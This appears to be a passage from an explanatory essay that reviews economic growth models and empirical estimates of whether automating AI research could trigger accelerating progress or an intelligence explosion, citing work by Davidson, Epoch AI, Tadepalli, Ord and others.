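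The median was three years, but a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson used his own judgment to adjust for what the model leaves out, which widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years. His median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043.

That date is from 2023, and several of the inputs behind it now look too cautious. Davidson deliberately assumed that the efficiency of training algorithms doubled only every 2.5 years, although most measurements at the time suggested one to two years. Three studies that Epoch AI cited in 2025, two of them older than Davidson's report, put it at 9 to 16 months. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring the date forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. In his rough arithmetic, a software doubling time of one year cuts the 8 years to a little over 5, before AI does any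 of the research. He also described AI investment as tens of billions of dollars a year, but by 2025 a single project, OpenAI's Stargate, had commitments of $500 billion. AI companies now increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, which was still mostly a prediction in 2023.

The 10,000-fold gap is harder to update because nobody has a good count of how many cognitive tasks AI can readily automate. Without that count, nobody can say whether the transition Davidson models has started, or exactly when.

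### GATE: an economy that invests in its own automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) has a similar core but gives investment a larger role. It has three modules.

The first turns money into effective compute. Spending on research improves chips and algorithms according to the research equation, with dollars in place of researchers. The gains fall to zero as each technology nears an assumed physical limit. Building chips quickly costs more per chip. Better software raises the effective compute of chips already in use, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

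The second module calculates how much automation a given amount of effective compute produces. Training automates no tasks until it passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in training automates the same additional share of tasks, until none are left. Letting an AI think for longer can partly replace training. In an example from the *GATE* paper (2025), a hundredfold increase in running time has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

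The third is an economy in which human and AI workers combine with capital and natural resources. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how automation will go.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. The result surprised Potlogea and Ho because the tasks still done by humans are supposed to limit growth.

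Davidson's formula helps explain the result. GATE's default setting for how strongly tasks depend on one another corresponds to an exponent of about 2.5 instead of 3. With 30% of tasks automated and AI workers abundant, the effective workforce can grow to at most 1/(0.7)^2.5, or roughly 2.5 times its original size. Bottlenecks of this strength limit how much output can rise at each level of automation, but an economy that reaches the limit within a few years still grows very fast during that time.

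Potlogea and Ho also ran a milder variant with three changes. Developers capture less of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to others, which lowers the maximum effective workforce at 40% automation from about 3.7 times its original size to 2.2 times. Even so, growth reaches 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

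The model's near-term predictions have fared badly. Its default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. In 2026 world growth was still near its usual 3% or so. The investment prediction failed even earlier, because the model's planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, fifty times the whole Stargate commitment. That is 24% of world output, and milder assumptions about research and investors only reduce it to about 15%. Unlike the planner, real investors don't know that full automation is coming, and many doubt it.

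This miss is strong evidence against GATE's dates but weaker evidence against the link between automation and growth, because the investment that was supposed to produce the automation never happened. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

Outside reviewers raised other objections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper, thought it made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions, in effect ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less extreme than his own median scenario. Another reviewer, in comments published by Epoch AI, admired the treatment of bottlenecks but objected that GATE holds constant how much human and AI work depend on each other, even though an AI that starts by assisting an expert may end up replacing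 them.

Greenblatt's objection matters more for an intelligence explosion. In GATE, training compute is valuable mainly because it raises the share of tasks that AI can do, so it falls to zero after full automation. Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near that point and beyond it. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the method for solving the model can't easily handle. GATE can therefore show how an economy might speed up on the way to human-level AI, but it is of little use for predicting how such an AI would then improve itself.

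### When does automated research explode?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) return to the research equation to ask how much of the research AI must do for growth to become explosive. In their model, progress in one field can speed up research in others. Better software and better chips both provide more AI labor, which speeds up research on both. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

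The technological loop is simple enough to work out by hand. Hold the number of chips fixed and set λ to 1. AI labor then grows at a rate G, the growth rate of software efficiency plus that of hardware efficiency. Let AI do a share f of the research in each field. Research effort there grows at f × G, plus whatever human researchers contribute, and dividing by β gives the field's rate of progress. Adding software (S) and hardware (H) together:

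G = (f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H) × G + the human contribution

The sum in brackets is analogous to the neutron multiplication factor in Fermi's reactor. If the sum is below 1, progress settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, each round of progress produces a larger one, and no steady rate exists.

Davidson and his co-authors use these values of β:

| Field of research | β | Effort needed to keep up the same growth after technology doubles | Automated share divided by β, at 10% automation |
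|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 2 times | 0.10 |
| Hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 0.50 |
| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 0.03 |

If AI does 17% of the research in both software and hardware, the sum is 0.17/1 + 0.17/0.2 = 1.02, just over the threshold of 1. Hardware accounts for five sixths of that sum. If AI does all the software research and none of the hardware research, the sum is exactly 1. Software then improves exponentially on a fixed stock of chips, and any increase in the sum makes the growth rate rise.

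Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. If the number of human researchers in both fields grows by 4% a year, G is 24% with no automation, 54% when AI does 10% of the research and 204% when it does 15%.

In the paper's main simulation, Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple version of their model to recent trends in AI and assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else. The simulated economy reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth, within six years. The arithmetic above makes this result less surprising. Full software automation contributes 1 to the sum, and automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Automating 5% of general research adds little directly, but it helps the economic loop by raising output.

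The weak point is the value of β for hardware. It reflects decades in which human engineers improved chips remarkably quickly for each increase in effort, and chips may not keep improving so easily. If β for hardware were 1, the threshold for automating both fields would be 50% instead of 17%. Factories also have to make the new chips before AI can run on them. A long manufacturing delay would slow the loop without changing the sum.

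Baumol's problem also remains. Using the automated share as an exponent assumes that more AI labor always helps. At 17% automation, each tenfold increase in AI labor raises research effort by about half. Under the stronger bottlenecks of Davidson's 2023 formula, 17% automation could never raise research effort by more than about 75%, however much AI labor was added, and the feedback loop would soon stall. According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The 17% threshold is then only a starting point, and AI would have to keep learning to do the work that humans still do.

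## Can growth equations describe an AI that improves itself?

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use better software as soon as it is ready. Much of the recent argument is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms keep speeding up AI progress while the stock of chips stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this case for the same reason. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

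### Replacing the researchers with programs

If programs do all the research, the research equation gives accelerating progress when λ is greater than β, because better software then adds researchers faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. To apply it to software, let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that a system twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers, which stays fixed. The amount of research labor is then

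L = CA

and efficiency grows at the rate δC^λ A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

The same r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling cumulative research makes software about 2.6 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but this larger workforce finishes it sooner. If r is 0.7, the workforce becomes only 1.6 times as large, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

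The first automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

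### How large is r?

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency tripled and the number of researchers doubled every year, r would be ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), comparing how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Their estimates range from 1 to 4, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that Eth and Davidson settled on a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the chips that experiments need. It puts the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%, if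 no regulation or other human decision slows it.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) report similar numbers in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, as do Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (Epoch AI) | 1.1 | |
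| Training image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | |
| Automated problem solvers (Epoch AI) | 3.5 | |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Software overall, adjusted by judgment (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it, so the data aren't enough to tell whether automated research would accelerate or fade.

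A modest r could still mean very fast progress. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or r = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means researchers become more productive as more of them work in parallel, whereas growth models normally assume that they duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, progress still becomes ten times as fast, in about 23 months. Both estimates assume that r stays at 1.39 and nothing else runs short.

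A worse problem with the historical data is that AI companies were buying far more chips during the years these studies cover. Some of the improvements credited to software, including the transformer (the design behind current language models), work well only on large amounts of computing power, so r would probably be lower with chips fixed than the data suggest. The measures of effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill, for example, counted the people who published papers in each field. However, most studies ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make their estimates of r too low.

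### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers test ideas by training experimental models, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. The strength of this compute bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which measures how easily a company can use more of one to make up for less of the other. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more, and more thinking always helps. If it is below 1, there is a limit to what any number of researchers can accomplish with a given stock of chips. At zero, thinking and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

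Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace employees with computing power. If this is easy, a company should buy many more chips per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in relative prices. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well into the range where chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

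Their other model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, because a technique that works on a small system may fail on a large one. Progress then depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Better algorithms don't raise this number, since they make the experiments and the frontier systems cheaper to train by the same proportion. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the shoe example. If it is zero, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, and in that case human researchers could cause one without AI.

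The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024 into one part research and three parts training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

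Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this, which would allow more research with each chip. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

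### Cheaper researchers and better researchers

The equation L = CA implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace one brilliant researcher. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, thinks this is implausible because it means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to make the same point when he ranked quality above quantity.

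Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Baumol's argument about slow sectors. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks without gaining any researchers.

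For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to humans. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

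Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within the ranges supported by published evidence. Both values exceeded 1, producing an explosion, in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though he warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. The firmer findings are that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and that knowing how fast efficiency really improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

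This improves on using a single r, but the high figure for capability calls for caution because it assumes that the 96 tasks in METR's test have roughly the same mix of lengths as AI research does, and that an AI that can do one four-hour task can do all four-hour tasks. The model also leaves out the chips used for experiments, so the compute bottleneck could still prevent the explosions that some simulations produced.

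### Does the curve really reach infinity?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a more basic objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever workers. He calls this an efficiency explosion. He thinks it may be a useful lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has yet modeled the intelligence explosion itself.

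He also questions the infinity in the equations. A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, as though each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a person or program first has to design, train and test a new system. The time this takes is the generation time, which also governed the speed of Fermi's reactor.

The equation dA/dt = A² gives hyperbolic growth. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1. If the improvement instead arrives in steps, with one generation per unit of time, each new A equals the old A plus its square, and the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. At time 1, when the smooth curve reaches infinity, the stepped version has reached 2. After that it grows doubly exponentially, with the number of digits roughly doubling each generation, but it remains finite at every date.

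With a fixed generation time, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date under any rule for improvement, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. A can do so only if generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months, and A reaches infinity even if each adds only 1. If generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit and A never reaches infinity, however much each generation adds. The speed of Yudkowsky's researchers on ever-faster chips reached infinity because each doubling halved the time to the next.

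Ord doubts that real generation times can shrink toward zero. An AI can rewrite the code that manages its own tools in seconds, but he expects these gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades to develop. He thinks a plausible explosion would speed up while automation shortened each generation, continue as very fast exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

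His result also corrects Chalmers's remark that taking logarithms might make an explosion disappear. Logarithms turn exponential growth into a straight line, but if A reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An infinite METR time horizon, for example, would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test.

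No finite run of data can show which path AI is on. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it could be growing hyperbolically, or it could be following e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never reaches infinity. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration now, but r could fall later. The possibility that growth stays finite is limited comfort to anyone worried about the next few years. The stepped version of A² grows more than three-million-fold in five generations, and Ord notes that a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress each year.

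The best-known forecast of an explosion, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), uses research multipliers instead of r. A multiplier of 5 means that AI makes algorithms improve five times as fast as human researchers would alone. The scenario assigns 5 to an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, 25 to one that outperforms the best AI researchers, 250 to one far beyond them, and 2,000 to a general superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long humans would take to get from each stage to the next, then used the multipliers to shorten those times. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median. The main criticism, by a physicist who blogs as titotal, concerns the model behind the scenario's dates. In one of its curves, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the last, so the horizon reached infinity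 within a few years almost regardless of where AI started, and little evidence supported that shape. In December 2025 the team released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later, mostly because they expected less help from AI before that point.

### Is AI already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a threshold that companies could check. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. In their rough calibration, algorithms and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For progress to be self-sustaining, each extra point must raise research productivity by at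 least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, the company's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the fourfold figure is probably too high and the true return was probably below 9%. But the 9% is an average, and returns were rising over the period. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining but might become so soon.

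Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, as Chan and colleagues report. The company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. It has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. If the estimates are right, the speed of the rise is more striking than the level. A 26% share is still far from enough under the 2026 explosion condition of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which requires AI to do all the software research if it does none of the hardware research.

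AI's record on individual research tasks is mixed. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing a project's next step, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that came up with its own research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers accepted one of its papers for a machine-learning workshop, although workshops can be less strict than main conferences. But they report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

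If AI stays better at some kinds of research than others, the loop could produce a spurt of progress and then stall. AI is already good at making existing code run faster, a task where a program can check every attempt. But code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. After that, gains have to come from ideas that are slower and more expensive to test.
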